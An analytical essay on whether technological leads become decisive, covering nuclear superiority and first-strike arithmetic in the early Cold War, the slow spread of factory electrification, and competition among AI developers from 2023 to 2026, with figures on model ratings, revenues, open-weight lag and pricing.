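Suppose country A is thinking of attacking country B, which has 1,000 warheads. A knows where 950 of them are, each at its own base. The other 50 are on submarines that A can't find. Each warhead that A fires at a base has an 80% chance of destroying the weapon there.

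| Warheads A fires at each base | Total A needs | Warheads B has left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 950 | 240 |
| 2 | 1,900 | 88 |
| 3 | 2,850 | 58 |
| 4 | 3,800 | 52 |
| 10 | 9,500 | 50 |

A's first 3,800 warheads reduce B's arsenal from 1,000 to 52, and the next 5,700 destroy only two more. If 50 warheads are enough to destroy A's largest cities, A's leaders have little reason to attack, however many warheads they build.

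This result depends on the submarines. Without them, firing 3,800 warheads would probably leave B with only one or two, and A might be tempted to try it. So a large lead can still be valuable if the weaker side's weapons are easy to find and destroy. Most Soviet weapons were easy to find and destroy in the 1950s, when the Soviet Union relied on bombers parked at a limited number of airfields. Saturation therefore explains American caution in 1962 better than in 1950.

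### The Cuban missile crisis

In October 1962, American spy planes photographed nuclear missile sites that the Soviet Union was building in Cuba. At the time, the American lead was even larger in strategic weapons, those that could reach the other country's homeland, than in total warheads. Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons* lists 213 American warheads on intercontinental missiles, 151 on submarines and 6,847 for bombers. The Soviet Union had only a few dozen intercontinental missiles and perhaps 150 bombers that could reach the United States.

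Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, later estimated that the United States had about 5,000 strategic warheads to the Soviet Union's 300, or 17 to 1. He didn't think this lead made a first strike usable, because some Soviet weapons would have survived. On his figures, an attack that destroyed 95% of the Soviet warheads would have left 15, enough to kill millions of Americans.

President Kennedy demanded that the Soviet Union remove its missiles from Cuba, and American forces went to their second-highest level of alert. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, withdrew the missiles. In return, Kennedy promised publicly not to invade Cuba and privately to remove American missiles from Turkey. Downes and Glaser count this as a successful nuclear threat but note that both sides gained something.

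It is hard to tell how much of the American success was due to having more warheads. The United States also had far stronger conventional forces around Cuba, and could have invaded the island or kept up its naval blockade without using a nuclear weapon. Khrushchev had started the crisis despite having far fewer warheads. He had also been behind when he tried to force Western troops out of West Berlin in 1958 and 1961.

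### Do states with more warheads win more often?

Two studies in the same January 2013 journal issue reached opposite conclusions about the value of nuclear weapons. Kroenig (2013), in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, argued that superiority helps because the side with more weapons would suffer less in a nuclear war and is therefore more willing to risk one. Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013), in *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, argued that nuclear weapons are "uniquely poor instruments of compellence". The results in this table come from the books in which both sides later developed their cases.

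| | Kroenig | Sechser and Fuhrmann |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 52 pairings of states in 20 crises, with nuclear weapons on both sides | 210 threats from 1918 to 2001, by states with or without nuclear weapons |
| Success | A state achieves its basic goals | The target complies before the challenger uses force |
| Main comparison | More warheads against fewer | Nuclear weapons against none |
| Result | The superior side is over ten times as likely to succeed | Nuclear states succeed 20% of the time, others 32% |

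Kroenig's result appears in *The Correlates of Nuclear Crisis Outcomes*, a chapter of his 2018 book. Perkovich reports the other figures in a review of Sechser and Fuhrmann's 2017 book, and adds that states with nuclear weapons succeeded only 16% of the time when their target had none. Sechser and Fuhrmann also examined 348 territorial disputes, in which nuclear states won concessions 35% of the time and other states 36%, so by this measure nuclear weapons made no difference.

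The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies define success differently. A state can achieve its goals in a crisis by keeping what it already has, as the Western powers did when they stayed in West Berlin. A study of compellence counts the same event only as a failed Soviet threat. Superiority might therefore help a state keep what it has without helping it take anything new. This can't be the whole explanation, because Sechser and Fuhrmann also found that larger arsenals didn't make compellence more successful.

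Both samples also have fewer independent cases than their totals imply. Kroenig's 52 pairings come from only 20 crises. Sechser and Fuhrmann found only ten successes by nuclear states, and three of these were the same event, in which Serbian forces withdrew heavy guns from around Sarajevo after threats from the United States, France and Britain. Counting that event once would lower the nuclear states' success rate to about 17%.

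Nuclear weapons could be useful despite a low success rate, because they may encourage a state to ask for more. Suppose a nuclear state demands ten islands and gets them 20% of the time, while a state without the bomb demands three and gets them 32% of the time. The nuclear state fails more often but gains an average of two islands per attempt, about twice as many as the other state. Sechser and Fuhrmann checked whether nuclear states make threats only when the stakes are unusually high and found no sign that they do, but critics have questioned how they measured stakes.

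Downes and Glaser raise the more basic problem that most of the cases contain no nuclear threat. They found that only 6 of the 50 threats made by nuclear states in Sechser and Fuhrmann's data, and only 17% of Kroenig's pairings, included one. Sechser and Fuhrmann included the other cases on purpose, to test the common belief that nuclear weapons influence every dispute even if nobody mentions them. Their data are good evidence against that belief but much weaker evidence about what happens when a government does threaten to use the bomb.

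Of the ten nuclear threats that Downes and Glaser identified, three plausibly succeeded: the American threats to Japan in 1945 and the Soviet Union in 1962, and a Soviet threat to China in 1969. That 30% success rate is close to the rate for threats by states without nuclear weapons, but with so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

They also explain why the balance of warheads may not predict who wins a nuclear crisis. An outgunned government that doesn't care much about the issue will usually back down before a dispute becomes a nuclear crisis. Those that stay in tend to care a great deal, which offsets their weakness. The balance should matter more when a nuclear threat comes as a surprise, as it did to Japan, because the target hasn't already taken it into account. This is sensible, but the evidence is thin. Two of the other surprise threats, by the Soviet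 Union during the Suez crisis of 1956 and by the United States to Egypt in 1973, probably had little effect.

Other researchers doubt that one average can describe all these events. *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) argues that different nuclear crises follow different logics, so results depend on which cases researchers choose and how they classify them. Logan (2022), in *The Nuclear Balance Is What States Make of It*, found from archives and interviews that American and Soviet leaders judged the balance inconsistently and subjectively. Warhead counts also leave out much of what determines nuclear strength, such as whether the weapons would survive an attack. Higgins, Huff and Strezhnev, in *Survivability Not Superiority*, centre their reply to the 2013 studies on survival, which fits the submarine example.

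### If a leader had been willing to strike

All these studies describe a world in which leaders held back. In September 1950, the US Air Force suspended Major General Orvil Anderson, the head of its Air War College, after he told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet Union's "five A-bomb nests in a week" if ordered to. The United States then had about 299 warheads to the Soviet Union's five. A president who had given that order, and repeated it whenever the Soviet Union tried to rebuild, might have kept the monopoly.

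An attack would have been harder than Anderson suggested. American spy planes didn't begin regular flights deep over the Soviet Union until 1956, so the Air Force couldn't be sure where all the weapons and factories were. The Soviet army might have occupied western Europe in response. The United States had too few bombs for such a campaign in 1946, and by 1955 the Soviet Union had about 200 of its own. The best opportunity probably came in the early 1950s, when the American stockpile was growing quickly and few Soviet bombers could reach the United States.

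Truman's government considered a preventive war in 1950 and rejected it, partly because it doubted that bombing alone would force a surrender and thought most Americans would find a surprise attack abhorrent. A more ruthless government with the same weapons might have attacked. Whether the United States had what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage in those years therefore depends partly on how many deaths its leaders would have accepted, in western Europe as well as the Soviet Union.

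## Electrification: how broad technologies spread gains and erode early leads

Electric motors added little to American output until thousands of factory owners had rebuilt their factories around them. That took about forty years, which gave other countries time to learn to do the same. The American government, by contrast, could build atomic bombs in a few guarded laboratories and factories.

Economists call electricity a general-purpose technology, meaning one that keeps improving, has uses across most of the economy, and makes other inventions more useful.

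### From one big engine to a motor on every machine

*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how factories worked before electricity. A steam engine or water wheel turned metal shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts connected the shafts to the machines, which had to stand in rows alongside the shafts. The shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and if a shaft broke, everyone in the room had to stop work.

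American manufacturers probably first used electric motors in 1883, a year after Thomas Edison began selling power. They initially replaced the steam engine with a motor and kept the shafts and belts. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor drove 1,200 looms. The mill could draw its power from a dam upriver, but the work inside went on much as before.

The larger gains came when manufacturers gave each machine its own motor. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) explains that factories could be lighter, single-storey buildings because the walls no longer had to support heavy shafts. Owners could also arrange machines in the order of the work, which moved materials through faster, and alter one department without shutting down the rest.

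The table combines David and Wright's figures for electricity's share of factory power with Devine's figures for steam and productivity. Both productivity columns are indexes that start at 100 in 1879.

| Year | Main source of factory power | Output per hour worked | Output per unit of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1900 | Steam, about 80% | 146 | 70 |
| 1919 | Electricity, just over 50% | 187 | 49 |
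| 1929 | Electricity, nearly 80% | 322 | 75 |

Output per hour rose by 28% in the twenty years to 1919 and by 72% in the next ten. After falling for decades, output per unit of capital recovered by half. Productivity growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main groups of industries, so the increases probably had a common cause.

Homes were also slow to adopt electricity. *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* notes that only 3% of residences had electric lighting by the turn of the century, although the light bulb dates from 1879.

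David and Wright think factories changed slowly mainly because the old ones still worked and replacing them wasn't profitable. Cheap power from large central stations also became widely available only after about 1914. When investment boomed in the 1920s, firms could build new factories around electricity.

But the labor market changed too. The war and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, and after 1920 industrial wages were 50% to 70% higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier. Employers responded by hiring more carefully and keeping workers longer. David and Wright credit the surge to electricity and these labor changes together, so the table doesn't show how much electricity would have achieved alone.

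### What a ten-year start is worth

Suppose two countries have identical factories, and rebuilding a factory around electric motors raises its output by half. The first country starts ten years before the second, and each rebuilds 2.5% of its factories a year. The first country's lead in output peaks at 12.5%, just as the second country begins. The lead then shrinks, and it disappears fifty years after the first country started, when the second country finishes.

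If the second country can rebuild 5% of its factories a year, perhaps because it can copy layouts that the first had to discover, it catches up in year 20. By year 30 it has rebuilt them all and produces 9% more than the first country.

Britain's power supply was divided among many small local companies until Parliament set up a Central Electricity Board in 1926. Engineers built most of the national grid between 1929 and 1933, and by the end of the 1930s British manufacturers used electric power about as widely as American ones. David and Wright attribute this speed to Britain being a follower, able to adopt a mature technology without repeating the pioneer's mistakes. Japanese factories kept pace with American ones from the mid-1920s.

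However, Britain didn't catch up in productivity, even as copying eroded the American lead in equipment. Britain's manufacturing output grew 1.9% a year faster than its inputs of labour and capital between 1924 and 1937, up from 0.6% before the war, but the American figure for the 1920s was over 5%. The United States increased its lead over Britain and Germany in output per worker during that decade. One likely reason is that American high schools were producing many workers who could read, calculate and learn new routines, while British apprenticeships were declining and little had replaced them.

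### Who gained from electric factories

Britain could gain from electrification without America losing. When British factories installed motors, American factories still had theirs, and both countries could produce more with the same labour.

Much of the benefit also went to people who had invented nothing. Factory owners bought motors because they expected to save more than the motors cost, and the price of power fell substantially in real terms as utilities grew. Where factories competed, they had to pass on some of their savings to customers, including those abroad. Production methods also spread, as when Henry Ford publicised the engineering of his assembly line and other manufacturers copied it widely in the 1920s.

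This is very different from a patent race, but some conflicts remain. A government that worries about its relative military strength may see a rival's new factories as a threat, since a factory that makes cars efficiently can often make tanks.

### Jeffrey Ding's theory of great powers

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that general-purpose technologies also determine which countries become the leading economic powers. In his view, a country rises by spreading such a technology through its whole economy faster than its rivals do, and for this a broad base of competent engineers matters more than a few brilliant inventors. Many scholars had thought that a country rises by dominating a leading sector, a new and fast-growing industry whose profits it can largely keep to itself. In *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, Drezner, Wei and colleagues (2025) debate the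 theory with him.

Germany is one of Ding's main examples. In the late nineteenth century, it had the most celebrated chemical industry and some of the best scientists, but the United States pulled ahead in productivity. American firms used machine tools and interchangeable parts across many industries and applied basic chemical processes more widely. A century later, Japan dominated consumer electronics, but computers spread further through the American economy, which then had a productivity boom in the 1990s.

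Electricity fits the theory less well than these cases. Steam still drove about 80% of factory machinery in 1900, so electric motors can't explain much of the American rise before then. This is why machine tools matter so much to Ding's account. Electrification better supports another part of the theory, the long delay between a technology's appearance and its effect on productivity.

The political scientist Daniel Drezner objects that the theory only works in hindsight. Electricity is easy to recognize now as a general-purpose technology, but a government choosing between AI and green energy needs to know in advance which one will be. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen raise a similar problem about education and training. Ding doesn't specify which arrangements work best, so anyone applying the theory risks calling a country's institutions good simply because the technology spread there.

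Ding replies that researchers can identify likely candidates early, for example by counting how many fields have patents that mention a technology. He accepts that training arrangements vary, from evening lectures for mechanics in the first industrial revolution to computer science degrees in the third. His reply is a fair answer about identifying technologies, but it is less helpful to a government deciding which schools to build.

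David Kang's simpler explanation is that Japan failed to overtake the United States because it had far fewer people. But Ding points out that Japan's economy reached 71% of the size of America's in the early 1990s, whereas China's is now at about 65%.

### When an industrial lead became an empire

Wei and Solingen also ask whether diffusion can be understood apart from the hierarchy among states. The nineteenth century offers an obvious reason to doubt that it can. Britain and its neighbours industrialised first, and by 1914 European states ruled most of Africa and much of Asia. At Omdurman in Sudan in 1898, a British-led army with machine guns and modern artillery killed more than 10,000 opponents and lost about 50 soldiers.

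Industry wasn't the only cause. The East India Company took control of Bengal in the 1750s and 1760s, before steam power had transformed British factories. But industrial weapons and transport made later conquests much easier, and the conquered countries didn't have fifty years to catch up.

Countries that got the relevant technology in time did better. Ethiopia imported modern rifles and artillery and defeated an Italian army at Adwa in 1896. Japan built its own industry and defeated Russia in 1905.

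### Technologies that arrive but are little used

Empire isn't the only evidence against the hopeful story. Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, studied how 25 major technologies spread through 139 countries over two centuries. They separated the adoption lag, which is roughly the time between a technology's invention and its arrival in a country, from the intensity of use, which is how much the country uses it after it arrives. In simplified form, their model is

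$$y = b_1 + b_2t + b_3\ln(t-\tau-D)$$

where $y$ is the logarithm of how much a country uses the technology in year $t$, after adjusting for income and other national conditions. The technology's year of invention is $\tau$, and $D$ is the adoption lag. A longer lag shifts the curve to the right, while less intensive use lowers $b_1$ and shifts the whole curve down. Growth is fastest just after a technology arrives and then slows, so Comin and Mestieri could estimate the lag from the shape of the curve, even without a record of the first machine.

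The table gives some of their averages across countries, with the logarithms for intensity converted to percentages.

| Technology | Invented | Adoption lag in years | Intensity of use, relative to Western countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotton-spinning spindles | 1779 | 130 | 83% |
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 110 | 75% |
| Electricity | 1882 | 47 | 48% |
| Cars | 1885 | 36 | 27% |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 | 55% |
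| Internet | 1983 | 6 | 47% |

Across all 25 technologies, the average lag was 42 years, and non-Western countries used a technology about 47% as intensively as Western ones. Lags shrank more over time in poor countries than in rich ones, so new technologies now reach poor countries almost as soon as rich ones. But the gap in intensity of use tended to widen, though not steadily, as cars show.

Incomes also diverged. Average income per person in Western countries was 1.9 times that in non-Western countries in 1820, and 7.2 times in 2000. Comin and Mestieri find that the late arrival of technologies explains much of the divergence in the nineteenth century, and less intensive use of them explains the divergence in the twentieth. In their model of economic growth, the two trends together produce 75% of the increase in the income gap.

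That 75% isn't necessarily the share that better access to technology would have prevented. Comin and Mestieri don't try to explain why use diverged, and the causes could include bad roads, costly credit, or politicians protecting old industries. Their Western group also includes Japan, which was far from a leading economy in 1820, so the comparison partly selects for countries that later succeeded.

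Newer technologies may be breaking the pattern. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo extended the analysis to 31 technologies in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*. They found that, among technologies invented before 1990, one invented a century later than another was used about 25% less intensively in developing economies, relative to advanced ones. But for second-, third- and fourth-generation mobile networks, intensity of use in developing economies was 110%, 98% and 135% of the advanced-economy level. *How Intensively Are New Technologies Used?*, from the UN's intellectual property agency, WIPO, cites cheaper phones and not having to wire every building as reasons.

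These mobile figures count people who live within reach of a signal, whether or not they use it, so they are good evidence that the networks arrived but weak evidence of how people use them. For the internet, Fink and colleagues still put intensity of use in developing economies at only about 44% of the level in advanced economies.

Britain seems to have differed from much of the colonised world in two ways when it electrified. It had the engineers, capital and public institutions to use the technology once it arrived, and no foreign power conquered it while it was catching up. Many colonised countries had neither advantage, and foreign rule may have made it harder to build up the skills, capital and institutions they needed. The spread of a technology erodes a lead only if followers can use the technology and the leader doesn't overpower them first.

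### Whether AI can speed up its own adoption

Arvind Narayanan and the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly too. Their essay on AI as a normal technology distinguishes progress in AI models from the development of useful products, and both from changes in how people work. Models can improve within months, but organisations, laws and habits change much more slowly, so Narayanan and Kapoor expect the economic effects to take decades. They use the electric factory as a precedent, and argue that adoption will be especially slow where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine.

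Unlike an electric motor, which couldn't redesign a factory, an AI system can write the software that connects it to a company's records, test the connection and teach the staff to use it. Wei and Solingen raise the possibility that AI's ability to replicate itself will become the main reason it spreads.

How much this would help depends on what causes the delay. Suppose an insurer needs 15 months of technical work to hand its claims processing to AI, then 5 months for audits, staff negotiations and regulatory approval. If AI makes the technical work ten times faster, the total falls from 20 months to 6.5, so adoption is about three times as fast. Even if the technical work took no time, the other 5 months would remain. A new insurer with no old system to replace might move faster, as the new factories of the 1920s did.

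Faster adoption could shrink or enlarge a lead. If everyone can buy AI that installs itself, followers will catch up sooner than they did with electricity. If the leader keeps the best systems for its own use, it could transform its economy before its rivals have begun to transform theirs.

Small productivity gains in the first years would fit both Narayanan and Kapoor's view and the view that AI will soon begin installing itself widely. David and Wright faced a similar problem in 1999, when computers had not yet produced a sustained surge in productivity. They thought the history of electrification showed that it was too early to be disappointed, but not that a surge was certain.

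## Competition between AI developers, 2023 to 2026

Access to AI spreads much faster than electric motors did. Several companies sell access to frontier models, the most capable AI models available at a given time, and a customer can start using one within minutes. Others release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The leading models have become much harder to tell apart since 2023, but a few developers still earn far more than the rest.

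### How close the models are

Users of the Arena leaderboard enter a prompt and vote for the better of two unnamed models' answers. The site converts the votes into ratings similar to chess's Elo ratings. In early 2023, OpenAI's best model had 1,322 points and Google's had 1,117, which means voters would prefer OpenAI's answer about 76% of the time. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives the ratings for March 2026 as 1,503 for Anthropic, 1,495 for xAI, 1,494 for Google and 1,481 for OpenAI. With 22 points between first and fourth, voters would prefer the first model over the fourth only 53% of the time. A year earlier, the gap between first and fourth was 97 points.

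First place also changes often. *资本开支越大，领先窗口越短* (心怡, 2026), a Chinese article on why leads in AI are getting shorter, counts 21 changes in 39 months, so the average leader lasted less than two months. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro lasted longest, at five months. This count must treat each model separately, because companies have held first place for longer than their individual models. Successive versions of GPT-4 kept OpenAI first for more than a year, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed them in March 2024, according to MUFG's *Global AI LM Rankings in July 2026* (2026).

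The gaps have also narrowed well below the top four. Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, found that the gap between the first and 10th models on Arena shrank by 53% between July 2024 and September 2026, and the gap between the first and 50th by 66%. They also studied 106 occasions on which a developer replaced its best model. For every extra 10 points by which the old model trailed in a category such as coding, the new one gained about 4.8 points more. Luck may account for some of this, since a model with an unluckily low rating tends to have a successor that looks better. Raman and colleagues estimated that effect at only about 1 point by splitting one set of votes at random. Developers have still kept some of their particular strengths.

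Another way to measure a lead is in months. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many tests into a single index of capability. On this index, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. They have scored an average of 8 points lower, about the same as the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI earlier estimated the lag at three months.

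The lag depends on the task. In hacking and other cyber skills, it was six to seven months in October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports a British government estimate of four to seven months. The lag also depends on how it is measured. Stanford HAI concludes from Arena votes that the gap between American and Chinese models has "effectively closed", while Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have been seven months behind on average since 2023. Two models may answer an ordinary question equally well even if only one can do a much harder task.

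### Whether the better model earns more

According to *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race* (Pejic, 2026), Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and OpenAI took in $10 billion. A year earlier, OpenAI had taken in more than Anthropic.

| | Revenue, third quarter of 2025 | Revenue, third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $1.4 billion | $17 billion |
| OpenAI | About $3.5 billion | $10 billion |

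Fortune took Anthropic's 2025 figure from a securities filing. OpenAI's figure is an estimate based on The Next Web's report that OpenAI's revenue had almost tripled in a year. Google's AI revenue is hard to compare with either, because Google sells much of its AI as part of its office software and cloud services.

OpenAI went from earning about 2.5 times as much as Anthropic to about 0.6 times as much in less than a year, so a large revenue lead did not protect it. The new gap may be smaller than it looks. Axios reported in October that Anthropic counts sales through partners in full, and that counting OpenAI's sales the same way had raised an estimate of OpenAI's annual revenue from $50 billion to $70 billion. A similar adjustment would put OpenAI's third-quarter revenue at about $14 billion.

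The small rating differences at the top of Arena explain little about who earns the most. Anthropic's 22-point lead is a ratio of about 1.13 on the scale of playing strength that underlies Elo ratings. If that lead caused the revenue ratio of 1.7, the amplification would be about 4, or about 1.5 after the accounting adjustment. But xAI also had a higher rating than OpenAI, and Pejic says that xAI's model, Grok, lacks clout in the market.

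Anthropic's choice of customers probably matters more. The company gets about 80% of its revenue from businesses and developers, according to 心怡, and its coding product, Claude Code, was earning $1 billion a year within six months of opening to the public. Pejic thinks OpenAI was wrong to put consumers ahead of businesses, and cites an estimate by Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, that Anthropic receives 55% of what companies spend on language model APIs.

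The leading AI developers earn far more than their close followers. In July 2026 Anthropic's revenue was running at over $60 billion a year, while that of Moonshot, a leading Chinese developer, was running at about $300 million. Anthropic's revenue was about 200 times Moonshot's, although their models were probably less than a year apart in capability. The quality of Moonshot's models explains only part of this gap, because Moonshot also chose to publish its models' weights, which lets other companies run them without paying it for each use.

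### Copies that cost money

A developer can copy a finished model almost for free, but every answer uses electricity and chip time. Free users are therefore much more expensive for an AI company than for most software companies. 心怡 reports that OpenAI had about 900 million weekly users, of whom about 59 million paid, and that serving the rest lowered its gross margin from 40% to 33% in 2025.

Computing power is also in short supply. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for tokens, the pieces of text that models read and write, appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. The best developer therefore can't serve everyone, so the second-best still has customers and needn't cut its price to almost nothing.

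China had a severe price war in 2024. In May, the developer DeepSeek set its price at a hundredth of GPT-4 Turbo's. Within about two weeks, ByteDance advertised a price 99.3% below the industry's, Alibaba cut its own by 97%, and Baidu made its main models free. Large companies could treat the losses as a way to win customers for their cloud services. Start-ups had no cloud income, and some paid more to run a model than their larger rivals charged customers to use one.

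Competition can't hold prices below the cost of running AI models for long, even when the models are very similar. Prices rose after some competitors gave up. The start-up 01.AI stopped training very large models in January 2025, and by August more than 70% of the 17 suppliers in one survey were raising prices. In July 2026, Moonshot priced its new Kimi K3 at $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written, the same as the standard price of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet.

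### How easily customers can leave

Many customers use more than one model. The company behind the coding tool Cursor combines models from several developers. Google's Gemini agent, launched in October 2026, chooses between Google's own models and Anthropic's Claude for each job, according to *Patience on AI* (Patience, 2026). When software chooses the model, a developer that falls behind can lose work without any customer deciding to leave. Patience argues that whoever chooses the model will own the customer relationship, so Google could gain control over buyers even when they are using Claude.

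Raman and colleagues looked at usage on OpenRouter, a marketplace where customers can reach hundreds of models. They counted the "effective number" of developers as

$$N = \frac{1}{\sum_i s_i^2}$$

where $s_i$ is each developer's share of the tokens. Four developers with equal shares count as 4, but if one has 97% and the other three have 1% each, they count as about 1.06. This number grew 2.7-fold between January 2025 and August 2026. Models within 150 points of the Arena leader handled 70% of the tokens, so customers were spreading their work mostly among strong models. But people who use a marketplace for comparing models are probably unusually willing to switch, and some of the traffic comes from automatic routing.

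Other evidence suggests that businesses stay with their AI provider. Anthropic's chief financial officer has said that its net revenue retention is over 500%, meaning that customers from a year ago now spend, on average, more than five times as much. 心怡 attributes this to switching costs, because a company that has built a model into its daily work would have to rework those processes to leave. But the figure alone doesn't establish that customers stay. If ten customers each spent $100, and four left while the other six raised their spending to $900, net revenue retention would still be 540%.

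A few customers may also have considerable power over Anthropic. About a fifth of its $16.3 billion revenue in the first half of 2026 came from two of them, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Patience cites.

In *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) model a switching cost that builds up through use. Before a rival developer arrives, a business adapts the first developer's model to its needs and learns how that model behaves, which makes later versions easier to adapt.

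Suppose an insurer must spend $40,000 to adapt the next version of the model it already uses, or $90,000 to adapt an equally good rival's. The first developer can charge up to $50,000 more than the rival without losing the insurer. Openness makes a developer's model more attractive at first, but it can also make it easier for customers to leave later. If the first developer has published tools that also work with the rival's model, adapting the rival's might cost only $60,000, and the first developer's advantage falls to $20,000.

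Xu and colleagues find that the first developer's best strategy depends on how much a customer learns from using its model. If the customer learns little, the developer should be fully open, charge a high fee and accept losing the customer when the rival arrives (Harvest). If the customer learns more, the developer should keep the high fee but disclose less (Defend). If the customer learns a great deal, the developer should charge a low fee and be fairly open, so that the customer uses the model heavily and gains enough experience to stay (Dominate).

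In this model, a law that requires full openness can backfire. It may make leaving so easy that a developer gives up on keeping the customer, stops offering the low fee and immediately charges as much as it can. The harm can disappear if customers can take their experience with them to a new AI model. Xu and colleagues don't measure how much customers learn, so their work explains how lock-in could arise but not how strong it is. AI agents that adapt software themselves could weaken lock-in.

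### How a model can set the price without winning the market

In June 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro came close to the performance of OpenAI's o3 at a quarter of the price, and OpenAI cut o3's price by 80%. An open-weight model can push prices down even more, because any company with enough chips can run it and compete to sell access.

Suppose a closed model is worth $10 to a customer for each task, while an open-weight one is worth $9 and costs $1 to run. If competing suppliers sell the open model at cost, the customer gains $8 by using it, so the developer of the closed model can charge at most $2 instead of $10. At $1.99 the developer gets every sale, so the open model limits the price even with no market share. According to Patience, open-weight models in the real market also "don't need to win market share to set the price".

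Competition from open models does not limit a closed model's price if only the closed model can do the job. A customer who values the task at $10 might then pay nearly $10. A lead of a few months can therefore be worth a great deal on such a task, but very little on one that open models can also do.

Imitation keeps reducing the number of tasks that only the leader can do. DeepSeek's open-weight R1 matched OpenAI's o1 four months after o1's release, starting from a base model that cost about $5.6 million to train. Researchers move between companies and publish many of their methods. Followers can also train a model on a stronger model's answers, a technique called distillation, so each answer a leader sells can help a rival catch up. Anthropic has accused Moonshot of distilling Claude to build Kimi K3. Moonshot denies this and credits its own design.

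American companies are using Chinese open-weight models too. In November 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees reported that start-ups and large firms were adopting the models because they are cheap, effective and easy to customise. The chairs' examples included Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of Cursor, according to The Record. The chairs regard this as a security risk, warn that removing the models later could take years, and want to bar them from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure.

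Such rules would also affect prices, since a customer barred from using the open model can't threaten to switch to it. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic warned officials in Washington about the risks of Chinese open models, while nearly 200 start-ups asked President Trump not to block them. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, published a letter in favour of open weights. Within three days 77 organisations had signed it, and OpenAI signed later. Nvidia sells chips, so it gains when cheaper models lead to more use.

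### One trend measured in two ways

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) argued in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* that cheap models will eventually catch up with expensive ones, because each increase in computing power improves a model by less than the one before. All three also co-wrote *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), which showed that whether cheap models catch up depends on how one measures performance.

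They compare two developers who start with the same effective computing power, $C_0$. This is the computing power that goes into training, adjusted for improvements in methods. One developer spends the same amount every year, but chips and methods improve, so its effective computing power grows by a factor $a$ each year. The other also increases its spending and grows by a larger factor, $b$. If $P(C)$ is the performance that computing power $C$ buys, the cheap model catches up if

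$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\left[P(b^tC_0)-P(a^tC_0)\right]=0$$

where $t$ is the number of years. Fogelson and colleagues estimate that chips improve by a factor of 1.36 a year and methods by 2.8, so $a$ is about 3.8. Frontier developers also triple their spending each year, so $b$ is about 11.4. After twelve years, the frontier developer has more than 500,000 times as much computing power as the other.

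If performance has an upper limit, as a test score does, the model with less computing power still catches up. Both models' scores approach the same limit, so the gap between them shrinks to zero even as the gap in computing power grows rapidly.

If performance has no upper limit, the result depends on how fast it grows with $C$. If performance equals $\log C$, the gap is $t\log(b/a)$, which widens by the same amount every year. If performance equals $\log\log C$, the gap settles at $\log(\log b/\log a)$, or about 0.6 with the estimates above. Fogelson and colleagues prove that, as long as performance grows reasonably smoothly, the gap vanishes only if performance grows more slowly than $\log\log C$.

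The gap between two models can shrink on one measure of a skill and grow on another. Suppose a cheap model makes a fatal error in 0.1% of the steps of a task, and a frontier model in 0.01%. On a task of 100 steps, they succeed about 90.5% and 99% of the time. The longest task that each can finish half the time is about 693 steps for the cheap model and 6,931 for the frontier model. If both become ten times as reliable, their success rates on the 100-step task rise to about 99% and 99.9%, and the gap shrinks from about 8.5 percentage points to 0.9. But the gap between the longest tasks they can finish half the time grows from about 6,200 steps to about 62,000.

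The next table applies this to software tasks. It uses Fogelson and colleagues' formulas, which draw on measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR measures how long tasks take skilled people, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. For frontier models, this length has doubled about every seven months. Both developers in the table start at GPT-4's level in March 2023.

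| Years after GPT-4 | Frontier model's success on one-hour tasks | Cheap model's success on one-hour tasks | Task length the frontier model completes half the time | Task length the cheap model completes half the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 12% | 6 minutes | 6 minutes |
| 4 | 89% | 56% | 11 hours | 1.3 hours |
| 8 | 99.8% | 92% | 1,300 hours | 18 hours |
| 12 | 99.997% | 99.1% | 154,000 hours | 250 hours |

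On one-hour tasks, the gap rises to 33 percentage points and then falls below 1. The gap in task length grows from zero to more than 70 years of full-time work. Fogelson and colleagues call such results stylised estimates, not forecasts. The last row in particular assumes that two trends continue unchanged for a very long time.

Even the shrinking gap can matter to some customers. In the last row, the cheap model fails on one-hour tasks about 250 times as often as the frontier model. Someone who wants a first draft of a report won't care, but a bank that runs a million such tasks a day would have about 8,600 daily failures with the cheap model and about 34 with the frontier model.

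Unlike the cheap developer in the table, many open-weight developers are increasing their spending too. If they stay four months behind while task lengths double every seven months, their models will always handle tasks about two thirds as long as frontier models can. The gap in hours would still keep growing.

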